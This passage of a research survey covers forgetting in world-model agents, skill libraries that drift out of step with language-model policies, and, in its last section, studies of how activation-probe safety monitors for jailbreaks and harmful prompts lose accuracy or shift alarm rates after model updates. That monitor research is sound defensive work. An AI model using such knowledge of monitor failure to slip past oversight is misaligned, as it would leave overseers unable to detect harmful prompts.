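| Self-imitation | 0.38 → 0.85 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.66 → 0.85 | 3 of 3 |

Self-imitation needed between 2,000 and 7,500 updates, while reinforcement learning failed with 20,000. Since the retrained actors did well in the real maze, the frozen world model must have predicted the effects of actions well enough for the actors to learn the task. However, two of the three actors started at 0.66, above the 0.6 threshold for retention, so in those runs self-imitation improved a skill that had weakened but had not been lost.

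Nijjer concludes that the failure comes from using reinforcement learning to turn the world model's knowledge into behavior. The experiment supports this for Dreamer's standard settings. Nijjer lists untested possible causes, including a critic that overestimates future rewards and noisy updates that disturb other skills, so a more pessimistic critic or smaller updates might have let reinforcement learning succeed.

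In one of the failed runs, the score on another task fell to 0.08 while reinforcement learning was retraining the actor on SimpleCrossing. The world model was frozen, so the code could not have drifted, and the actor must have forgotten that task through its own updates. This is the clearest case of forgetting in the actor alone, although it is only one run.

### Dream rehearsal

Nijjer then built self-imitation into ordinary training, under the name dream rehearsal. After every 2,000 steps in the current task's environment, the agent does the following 50 times for each earlier task:

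1. It samples recorded states from that task's stored episodes and encodes them with the current world model.
2. It imagines 15 steps from each state, with the current actor choosing the actions.
3. It grades each imagined rollout.
4. It trains the actor to copy the actions in the top 25% of rollouts.

The world model and critic train as before, and the agent needs no extra weights. The algorithm keeps a separate store of episodes for each finished task, so the boundaries between tasks must be known, although Nijjer describes the method as free of task labels.

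Grading the imagined rollouts was the hardest part. LavaGap episodes last about 10 steps, so the episode ended before the last imagined step in 99.7% of the 15-step rollouts. The first grading rule counted value after the end of the episode, where the world model's output was meaningless. As a result, the agent walked into the lava in 10–38% of the rollouts that the actor copied for this task. A second rule gave less weight to steps the agent was unlikely to reach, but it ranked aimless wandering above success because the critic predicted large rewards for an agent that was still wandering.

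The final rule is

score = 10 × [G > 0.3] + G + γ^H p_H V

where G is the total predicted reward within the rollout. Each step's reward counts in proportion to the probability that the episode is still running, and the discount factor γ reduces later rewards. The bracket equals 1 if G exceeds 0.3 and 0 otherwise. H is the number of imagined steps, p_H is the probability of reaching the end of the rollout, and V is the critic's estimate there. If discounting is ignored, a rollout that reaches the goal for a reward of 0.9 and then ends scores 10.9. One that wanders without reward but ends with a critic's estimate of 0.95 scores 0.95. Without the bonus of 10, the wandering rollout would win.

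With the first grading rule, all three runs retained all four tasks, but the agent scored above the threshold on LavaGap in only 27%, 19% and 42% of the evaluations after learning it. The final rule raised these figures to 95%, 100% and 67%. All three runs also retained every task in a sequence of eight, with no score below 0.74. With four tasks, rehearsal added about 15% to the computation, and this overhead grows with the number of tasks.

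The criterion for passing is more lenient than it appears. Each phase ended once every task learned so far had scored at least 0.6 in three consecutive evaluations, and the final score is the average of the last three evaluations. A run could therefore pass even if its tasks were all above the threshold together for only those three evaluations. Plain replay still failed. Better evidence for rehearsal is that the agent scored above the threshold on SimpleCrossing in 153 of 160 evaluations after learning it.

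A simpler method copies the actions in the stored real episodes. Nijjer compared it with dream rehearsal, using the same number of updates for both and leaving out real episodes in which the agent had scored almost nothing. Copying real episodes also retained all four tasks in all three runs, but it scored lower on SimpleCrossing, with 0.630, 0.678 and 0.743 against 0.868, 0.751 and 0.825 for dream rehearsal. The average difference is 0.131, with a reported 95% interval of 0.073 to 0.238. Those limits are the smallest and largest of the three differences, so the interval adds little to the fact that dream rehearsal scored higher in all three runs. Imitation of either kind accounted for most of the improvement over plain replay, and imagination added a smaller gain.

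### Frozen policies and the drifting code

Another of Nijjer's experiments seems to contradict the first freezing test, in which a frozen actor scored almost zero on two tasks. Nijjer stored a frozen copy of the actor for each of the four tasks. A router compared the encoder's output for the current image with the average output for each task and switched to the actor stored for the closest one. When Nijjer supplied the correct actor instead, all five runs passed, even though the encoder's output had drifted in this experiment too.

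The two experiments differ mainly in replay. In the two-task test, the world model trained only on the new task, so nothing kept its codes for the old images from changing. In the four-task runs, it kept training on old episodes, which probably kept their codes close enough to the originals for most of the stored actors to keep working. A frozen component can still work after its inputs drift. The steering policy, for instance, would still turn the right way if its two inputs changed from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.3).

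Passing also required only a score of 0.6. The stored actor for SimpleCrossing, the hardest task, averaged 0.62 with a spread of 0.13, and this was the only reason that just three of the five runs passed when the router made the choice. Two runs changed between pass and fail when Nijjer evaluated the same agent twice. Nijjer attributes this to the quality of the stored policy. Drift could also explain it, since SimpleCrossing was the task whose actions no longer came out ahead under the new code. Scoring each stored actor with both the old and the final world model would measure the breakage directly, but Nijjer does not report this.

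Together, the experiments contain both failures:

| Set-up | Result on old tasks | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actor frozen, world model trains without replay | 0.0, 0.0, 0.07 | Breakage, from drift, lost knowledge or both |
| Stored actors frozen, world model trains with replay | All five runs pass with the correct actor | Too little breakage to fail, though some is possible on the hardest task |
| Both train with replay | SimpleCrossing falls to 0.35, 0.51, 0.25 | Forgetting in the actor, possibly made worse by drift |
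| World model frozen, actor relearns one task | Another task falls to 0.08 in one run | Forgetting in the actor |

The third row shows Nijjer's main finding, whose cause is still only partly known. The actor may have lost its ability to solve SimpleCrossing because training on new tasks overwrote its weights, or because it adjusted too slowly to the changing code. Dream rehearsal does not separate the two causes, because it re-encodes old episodes with the current world model and so corrects for both.

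### The cost of a frozen world model

Freezing the world model rules out drift but limits what the policy can learn. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this with DWELL, an agent built on a vision-language model with 3 billion weights. One adapter turns that model into a world model and another turns it into a policy, which trains on predicted codes much as in Dreamer.

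In one test, Li and colleagues froze the world model's adapter after its initial training and let the policy continue to learn. On the puzzles Sokoban and FrozenLake, the agent at first did as well as the full version, then stopped improving while the full version continued to improve. Li and colleagues suggest that a better policy reaches situations that the initial training data did not cover, where a fixed world model makes poor predictions. The frozen world model therefore limited the policy on the task it was already learning, whereas Nijjer's failed at an entirely new task.

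Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them without further training in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. Prediction errors rose sharply when the input was the agent's position on the map, and much less when it was the distance to nearby obstacles. How long a frozen world model stays useful therefore depends partly on how its input is represented.

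The full version of DWELL shows that a policy can keep improving while its world model changes, at least when both train continually on the same task. Li and colleagues did not measure performance on old skills, so the result is not evidence about forgetting. As a compromise, *RAIL* (2026) lets the encoder train but penalises any resulting change in the policy's outputs.

### Evidence beyond grid worlds

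Nijjer chose small mazes so that every component of the agent would be small enough to freeze and probe in every run. A single counterexample from a small maze is enough to refute the claim that protecting the world model always protects the actor, but it cannot show how common or how large the problem is elsewhere. Nijjer used one order of tasks for each sequence length, and plain replay failed on only one of the four tasks.

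Replay sometimes works better even in MiniGrid. Kessler and colleagues trained an earlier version of Dreamer on three MiniGrid tasks, with 750,000 steps on each and a replay buffer that could hold most of those steps. Across 20 runs, average forgetting was −0.11, meaning scores on old tasks rose slightly, although the runs varied widely and the agent forgot some of DoorKey. Nijjer allowed at most 150,000 steps per task, so longer training may make the actor's skills more durable, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

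Alyahya and colleagues ran the largest test of replay on its own, training agents on six Atari games in sequence. They scaled scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the score of their agent trained on that game alone. Median forgetting was 0.115 for an agent whose buffer kept a sample of old experience, and 2.263 for a standard Dreamer agent whose buffer was the same size but kept only recent experience. The gap is partly due to the standard agent's unusually high scores on some games, which could fall further. With the games in reverse order, median forgetting was 0.264 and 0.893, respectively.

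Replay can therefore preserve a good deal of performance at this scale without separate rehearsal of the actor. But the comparison does not show that the world model was the part that needed protection, because Dreamer agents start imagined rollouts from the buffer, and a buffer with old episodes also gives the actor practice on old games. Retention was also incomplete. The agent's final median score across all six games was 0.553, a little over half of what training on each game alone achieved.

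Policies for simulated robots also lose old skills when they are trained on new tasks. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called an editor, to correct the actions of a frozen robot policy on 112 tasks. The editor raised the average success rate from 19% to about 94%. They then trained editors further on single tasks. For one version of the editor, replaying the earlier tasks during this training more than doubled its later success rate on them without lowering success on the new task, so without replay it had lost much of its earlier skill. Another version, even with replay, did worse on the earlier tasks than the frozen policy did without an editor. Both versions learned their own visual encoder, so the losses could come from changes in the encoder's output as well as from forgetting in the part that chooses the corrections.

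## Tests of policies whose skill library changes

Many agents built on language models keep a skill library, a collection of written or coded procedures for tasks they may meet again. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands, one skill is to heat an item in a microwave or on a stove before putting it down. A skill usually has a title and trigger conditions, which determine when the agent retrieves it, and content, which the agent adds to its prompt. The agent writes new skills from its successes and failures and may edit or delete old ones.

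Here the library is the upstream module, and the policy is the language model that reads it. Because skills are text, their owners can edit them in minutes, and so far more often than they can retrain the policy. The library and the policy can stop matching when someone edits the library, updates the policy, or changes the outside tools that the skills describe.

### Training a policy together with its library

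*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that train a policy and its skill library together. One step trains the policy's weights with the current library in its prompt. Another step proposes new versions of the library and keeps one that helps the current policy. The developers then deliver both and report the policy's success rate with that library.

The tests for accepting a skill differ. SkillRL adds a skill if it does not lower the reward on sampled attempts, and never removes it. ReSkill allows only eight skills, so a new one must beat an existing one. Evolving-RL sets a reward threshold, and ARISE keeps skills that improve its reward. All of them favor skills that suit the current policy, which Feng and colleagues idealise as a single acceptance rule. If J(θ, S) is the success rate of policy θ with library S, then round t keeps

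S_t = the library in C_t with the highest J(θ_t, S)

where C_t is the set of candidate libraries. They also assume that the last set of candidates includes every rewrite under consideration. A rewrite, in this sense, changes the content of existing skills but not which skills exist or when the agent retrieves them. Then, for the delivered policy θ*, the delivered library S* and any such rewrite S′,

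J(θ*, S′) ≤ J(θ*, S*)

The delivered library, S*, had the highest score of all the candidates, including S′, with the policy that trained with it. Replacing S* with S′ therefore cannot raise that policy's score. A rewrite may still help a policy that played no part in the selection, because S* was not chosen to maximize that policy's score.

The proposition gives the direction of the effect but not its size, since the peak could be flat. The assumption about candidates is also far from practice. SkillRL never rewrites a skill it has accepted, so its candidates never include a reworded library.

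A small model shows how the peak could become steep. A policy guesses a yes-or-no label from two noisy signals, the meaning of a skill and its wording, with strengths a and b. If N is the cumulative normal distribution, then

accuracy with the original wording = N(√(a + b))

accuracy after rewording = N(a / √(a + b))

With a = 1 and b = 0, accuracy is 84% both with the original wording and after rewording. If the accepted edits raise b to 3, accuracy rises to 98% with the original wording but falls to 69% after rewording. The edited policy then does worse than one that ignores wording, which stays at 84%, because it still gives weight to a signal that rewording has turned into pure noise.

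### Five kinds of edit

Feng and colleagues tested four methods in six settings. Besides ALFWorld, the tasks came from WebShop (online shopping), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), Mind2Web (website navigation) and AMC23 (competition mathematics). They froze each delivered policy and changed its library in five ways:

1. Rewording changes the words of a skill but keeps its meaning.
2. An incomplete version omits a necessary step or adds irrelevant material. The heating skill, for example, becomes an instruction to place the item anywhere.
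3. A misleading version replaces the strategy with a wrong one, such as skipping a required cooling step.
4. A change of composition adds, removes or swaps whole skills.
5. Removal leaves the policy with no skills.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the first three kinds. For these, the agent retrieved skills from the original library and the test replaced only their content, so differences in retrieval could not affect the result. Feng and colleagues score only these three and report changes of composition separately, because the libraries differ too much in size. They use removal as the baseline.

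| Setting | Original | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills | Share of benefit lost at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 71% |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 77% |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 | 68% |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 93% |
| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 | 52% |
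| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 54% |

The worst of the three edits lowered success by 4.9 to 12.6 percentage points, which erased 52–93% of the library's benefit. Every policy still did better with an altered library than with none. In three settings, the reworded version lowered success more than the incomplete or misleading versions did. The small model predicts the opposite, because reversing the wording signal should do more harm than removing it.

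### Rewording eight skills

ReSkill's library for ALFWorld lost the most from rewording. The policy succeeded on 76.9% of tasks with the eight original skills, 64.3% with the same skills reworded, and 63.3% with no skills. Rewording therefore removed 12.6 of the 13.6 points that the library had added. The remaining point equals one or two of the 140 test tasks, which is about how much the score varies between repeated evaluations.

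A reworded skill resembles the swapped encoder in the steering example, since the new text contains the same information in a different form. A policy retrained on the reworded skills should recover, though Feng and colleagues did not test this. An incomplete skill is closer to the collapsed encoder, because the policy's input no longer contains the missing step.

The comparison depends on the rewordings keeping their meaning. Two language models compared all 190 rewordings from the SkillRL and ReSkill settings with the original skills, without labels showing which was the original, and rated every pair equivalent. They also rated all 40 deliberately altered skills as different. One of the models had written the rewordings, but the other came from a different company, and a person who rechecked half the pairs agreed. A rewording can still affect an agent that has to type exact commands. One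 published example changes "take", which is a command in ALFWorld, to "grab".

Results from earlier versions of the same policy suggest that unclear wording is not the main cause. Halfway through training, the policy succeeded on 61.0% of tasks with the original skills, and rewording the skills lowered its success rate by only 0.3 points. By the end of training, rewording them lowered it by about 12 points.

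### The consistency rate

A success rate can stay the same while individual outcomes change, because new successes can offset new failures. Feng and colleagues therefore also report a consistency rate, the share of tasks whose outcome stays the same after rewording. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so some outcomes change even between two runs with the original library. The agreement between those two runs is the noise floor.

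Rewording the skill library lowered SkillRL's success rate on WebShop by only 0.9 points, but about 17% of tasks changed outcome (a consistency rate of 83.2%), compared with about 8% between two runs with the original library. Roughly 9% of tasks went from success to failure and 8% from failure to success. Across the six settings, 13–23% of outcomes changed after rewording, compared with 6–8% from randomness alone, and every setting failed the consistency test.

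The resistance rate is the share of tasks that a policy solves both without skills and with an altered library. ARISE's policy solved 75.3% of the mathematics problems without skills, but only 65.4% both without skills and with misleading ones. So it solved about 10% of the problems without skills but failed them with a misleading library. Randomness alone would account for about 3%.

### The source of the dependence

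To see when the dependence develops, Feng and colleagues tested the same final libraries and altered versions with policies saved during training. At the start of training, SkillRL's policy for ALFWorld succeeded on 5.2% of tasks with the final library, 12.1% with the misleading version and 21.7% with no skills, so the library hurt performance. By the end, any change to the library hurt performance. In five of the six settings, the loss from at least one kind of rewrite grew significantly over training.

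The growth was uneven. At one checkpoint in ReSkill's training on ScienceWorld, rewording cut success from 36.4% to 2.7%, but at the next it cut success only from 50.3% to 40.1%. Each setting was also trained only once, so the error bars cover only the randomness of evaluation, and another run might give a different curve.

Feng and colleagues attribute the policy's dependence on its skills' wording to the acceptance rule. They support this by showing that under the opposite rule, which keeps the library that is worst for the current policy, no rewrite could do further harm. But their experiments do not vary the rule, and training on one fixed wording might be enough to make a policy depend on it. People had written 55 of SkillRL's 91 ALFWorld skills before training began, so most of that library never had to pass the acceptance test. Testing a policy trained with a fixed library that no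 one had selected for it would distinguish between the two explanations.

The no-skills baseline should also be interpreted with care, because it is the score of a policy trained with skills and then tested without them. In a separate comparison on ALFWorld, SkillRL's policy scored 84.1% with its library and 57.6% without it, while a policy that had never used skills averaged 70.6% over its last five checkpoints and peaked at 87.5%. Feng and colleagues conclude that training with skills weakened the policy's ability to act alone. That conclusion is fragile, because the main audit gives SkillRL's policy 74.5% without skills, above the other policy's average, and the two policies ran in different versions of the environment.

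Feng and colleagues note, among other limits, that rewriting by a language model is not perfectly reproducible and that they did not test whether larger libraries or more training data would help. They offer no fix, but suggest training on many versions of a library instead of one. In their small model, this makes the policy rely less on wording but somewhat lowers its best score.

### Policy updates that change which skills help

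Updating the policy can change the value of a skill whose text stays the same. Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Next Rollout*, measure a skill's marginal utility, which is the policy's success rate with the skill minus its success rate with a control text that lacks the skill's specific guidance. They trained policies on six benchmarks with the libraries frozen and measured utility before and after every five training steps studied. The earlier and later versions of the policy both continued from the same recorded situations, 16 times with the skill and 16 times with the control.

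Of 47 skill estimates based on at least two tasks, 17 clearly fell and 19 clearly rose. With the 95% intervals that Wang and colleagues used, chance alone would produce only two or three clear changes.

A skill's utility can fall without hurting performance, which suffers only if success with the skill falls. If success with a skill stays at 80% while success without it rises from 50% to 80%, the skill's utility falls from 30 points to zero because the policy no longer needs it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that removes such skills. In one of its examples, the system retired a skill after the model's mastery of it rose from 0.5 to 0.97 while the skill's utility stayed at zero.

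Measuring utility takes many new attempts at each task, so Wang and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning in data that training had already produced. For each possible next token a (a word or part of a word) in a recorded situation, they calculate

δ(a) = change in log-probability of a with the skill − change in log-probability of a with the control

Suppose an update raises the probability of a useful action from 0.4 to 0.5 with the skill and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. Then δ = ln(0.5/0.4) − ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.88, which means the skill now adds less to the chance of that action than it did before. The method combines δ with the training estimates of which actions led to better results, and prioritizes skills whose influence has moved away from those actions.

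This signal distinguished skills whose utility was falling from those whose utility was rising with an average AUROC of 0.802, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the information about results, the size of δ scored 0.525. It reflected how much a skill's utility had changed but gave little indication of the direction.

Wang and colleagues then let a language model revise up to five high-priority skills after every five training steps. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the final success rate was 80.2%, compared with 70.5% when they picked skills at random for revision and 67.2% when they left the library unrevised. The reviser's input was also 77% shorter than that of a reviser given every failure. The method requires the weights of both versions of the policy, so someone who maintains a library for another company's model could not use it.

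Wang and colleagues' loop accepts a revised library unless it lowers the updated policy's validation score by more than 5 points. The library therefore still evolves to suit one policy, and they did not test whether the result holds after rewording.

### Damage from the library's own edits

A skill library can also get worse while the model that uses it stays frozen. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines library drift as the point at which accumulated skills lower an agent's expected success below what it would be with no skills. In their account, the agent adds skills without checking whether they help. Duplicates and outdated skills then crowd out useful ones in retrieval, and bad skills mislead the model without causing an error message.

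The experiment used a frozen model, Claude Opus 4.7, and 100 hard programming tasks, 60 for learning and 40 for evaluation. In each of 100 rounds, the model attempted the tasks and wrote new skills from groups of at least three similar failures. A selector chose one skill or none for each task. The standard version kept at most 50 active skills and retired those with poor records after 100 trials. The table compares average success on the evaluation tasks in the first ten rounds and the last ten.

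| Version | Change in success rate | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.328 | 50 |
| Limit of 100 skills | +0.317 | 100 |
| No guidance on how to write skills | +0.187 | 50 |
| Selector always uses the closest match | +0.077 | 42 |
| Model never receives the skills | +0.002 | 42 |
| Stricter retirement after only 20 trials | −0.019 | 2 |

Only the version that deleted skills too readily got worse, and it lost less than one task in 40. Doubling the limit on the number of skills hardly changed the average result but made the results more variable. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with no limit, so the experiment supports retiring skills carefully but does not show that accumulating them indefinitely causes harm.

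The scoring rule probably explains why strict retirement emptied the library. A skill's score is its successes minus its failures, divided by its trials. The strict version retires any skill that succeeds in half of its trials or fewer. Even the standard version retires a skill that succeeds in 40% of its trials, which scores −0.2, although the model succeeds on only about 26% of these tasks without skills.

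*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, presents a guarantee that average success will not fall more than a fixed margin below success with no skills. The proof assumes that a skill's score estimates its gain over having no skill, but the score does not measure that gain. The margin is also 0.35 under the standard settings, and the model scores only 0.26 without skills, so the guarantee would allow success to fall to zero.

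In other work, adding skills to a library seems to do harm mainly by making selection harder, but a growing library can still be better than none. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* finds that agents choose the wrong skill more often as a library expands, while the longer prompt does little harm. In *Selm* (2026), doubling a library from five skills to ten left accuracy at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two skills and marked down four. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that an unmanaged library improved performance by 2.1% on average over having no skills, and that deleting skills the agent had stopped selecting added 4.1%.

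Edits can also destroy knowledge. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) improved a small frozen model by editing its skill library. The system compared the model's failures with a stronger model's attempts at the same tasks, turned each comparison into an edit, and accepted the edit if the small model then solved that task. In one edit history, a spreadsheet skill contained a method for calculating bonuses across income tiers. A later edit fixed a real failure on another task but shifted the skill towards general advice to write executable code, which weakened the bonus calculation. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, although the lost knowledge was stored as text and no weights changed.

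In the histories, one library's rule about whether to include units in an answer also changed repeatedly to fit the latest case. Another library accumulated rules that applied only to particular spreadsheet cells.

Shi and colleagues' remedy gives the editing model access to the history of each rule and the attempts that led to it. With this access, the small model averaged 66.8% over five benchmarks with 38 rules in total, compared with 58.7% and 85 rules without it. The content of the rules must have contributed to the difference, because on a mathematics benchmark the score was 54.8% with four rules and 27.4% with five. These results come from single evaluation runs, and Shi and colleagues did not retest old tasks after each edit, so the amount of forgetting is unknown. Even without the history, the model scored higher on average with the libraries than the 43.5% it scored with no skills,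 so the lower scores would not count as library drift under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

*SkillFlow* (2026) reports that once an agent has saved an incorrect skill, it often repeats the same error on later tasks. Versioned storage makes it possible to restore an earlier skill, but someone must first notice the error.

### Changes in outside tools

A skill can fail when the software it describes changes, even if the library and the policy do not. A web address may move, or a package may drop a function. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat each skill as a set of assumptions about its environment. A version number in an installation command is an assumption the skill depends on, but the same number in a comment is incidental.

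The SkillGuard monitor uses a language model to decide which details a skill depends on, then checks only those. Its test set, DriftBench, contains 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. Of these, 174 are generated changes that break a skill, 107 are real breaking changes from software registries and change logs, and 599 are harmless. Some of the harmless cases change a real value, such as a version number in a comment, without affecting the procedure.

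SkillGuard found 76% of the known breaking changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the weakest. It raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless cases. A simpler monitor that checked every address and version number found 30% of the breaking changes and raised false alarms in 40% of harmless cases.

Fan and colleagues then used SkillGuard to check 49 real skills against live sources, without giving it any information about what had changed. They had already established that 22 of the skills were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and missed 10. It also flagged two others, which reviewers later decided were out of date as well. A warning from SkillGuard is therefore fairly reliable, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a skill still works.

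The warnings also helped with repairs. A language model that was told only that a skill was out of date repaired it in 10% of cases, compared with 78% when it was also told which assumption had failed. With a plain description of the change instead, it succeeded in 60% of cases, which was not significantly different from 78% in this sample. The test counted a repair as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one did not, so it did not show that an agent could carry out the repaired procedure. Repairs that required a new procedure were harder, and SkillGuard repaired none of the three skills whose login method had changed.

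## Tests of safety monitors after the monitored model is updated

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, called activations, and flags prompts or answers that look dangerous. The language model is the upstream module and the monitor is the downstream component. The rotation argument implies that an update can break the monitor even if the model still answers as well as before.

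Most of these monitors are linear probes. At a chosen layer of the model, the activations for a prompt form a vector x of a few thousand numbers, and the probe computes

score = w · x + b

from weights w and an offset b that it learned from labelled examples. It flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold T. Such monitors are attractive because the language model has already done nearly all the computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, at almost no extra cost. Engineers typically set T once, so that the monitor flags perhaps 1% of harmless prompts, and then leave both the probe and T alone.

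### Ranking and alarm rate

The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the monitor flags, and it depends on the threshold T. The AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on T.

Suppose five benign prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, four harmful ones score 5, 7, 8 and 9, and T is 5.5. An update then moves every score by the same amount:

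| Change in every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 |
| +2 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.95 |

The harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, whatever the shift. But the upward shift doubles the false alarms, and the downward shift makes the monitor miss a harmful prompt it used to catch. Moving T by the same amount as the scores would undo either change.

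An update can also weaken the signal, so that harmful and benign scores overlap more. This lowers the AUC, and choosing a new threshold then helps little. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated both a shift in scores and a weaker signal. A pure shift left the AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

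### Updates that damage the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how well frozen probes keep their ranking. The study used two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four monitors, which looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Three were LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, safety data or the removal of personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the main weights, and the last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantised model.

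Duan trained each probe at six layers and on five samples of the data. Three quantised versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
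| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave the activations mostly unchanged too. Merged and unmerged adapters did the same damage, so the cause must be the change in weights, not the way the adapter is attached.

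The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough to trust, but the percentages are less precise than the number of cells suggests, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters. The QLoRA and LoRA figures are also hard to compare, because the QLoRA figure covers only safety training while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data.

The frequency of large drops varied as much between monitors as between updates. Over all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cells for the personal-information monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the refusal monitor. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may explain part of the 57%. But safety training, which included refusals, left the refusal monitor largely intact, so retraining a behavior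 does not necessarily break the monitor for it.

Duan also tried to predict the damage using information available before an update, such as the layer, the type of update and how widely the probe separated its training examples. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, the predicted and actual changes in AUC had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For an unfamiliar model, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.64. Such predictions can help engineers decide which monitors to check first, but engineers still need to check them.

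### Evidence of drift

Duan applied the retraining test to 42 cells, training new probes on the updated models to separate drift from lost information. The median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC, so nearly all the damage in a typical cell was drift. At that rate, if an old probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe would reach about 0.948.

New probes need labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair without labels, called realignment. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns the new activations back into the old ones. The frozen probe h then reads the translated vector:

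score = h(A × new activations)

The method needs no labels because A depends only on pairs of activations, but it requires the old model or its saved activations for those prompts.

Of 216 cells in this test, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, and typical results were much better. For example, the personal-information monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned it to 0.853 to 0.861, close to its original 0.855. As a control, Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs of activations. These maps made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching the old code.

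### Updates that move the alarm rate

A model's internal directions can also rotate substantially without harming a probe's ranking of prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have learned only to predict text. The same probes were then applied, unchanged, to a chat version of each model and to a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector w, so rotation into other directions can leave it unaffected.

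The false-positive rate was less stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the successors trained on reasoning. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, and Tsatsos had not set the threshold to achieve any particular false-positive rate.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect at a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, froze both probe and threshold, and replaced the model with a publicly released successor. They ran 18 tests covering 16 updates, with two of the updates tested on two datasets each. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

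In ten of the 18 tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, though four of those were too close to doubling to be certain. In one it fell by more than half. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. Four of the updates show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
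| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last stage of training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 is an average of ratios, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) On a service with a million benign prompts a day, this would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the monitor raised fewer alarms and missed most of the harmful prompts. It is the only case of its kind in the study, and that update changed the model's configuration as well as its weights.

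Eight of the nine tests in the first phase of the study showed a doubling, compared with two of nine in the second. Most updates in the first phase turned base models into chat models, while most in the second were to models already trained for chat. The phases also used different prompt formats and data, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

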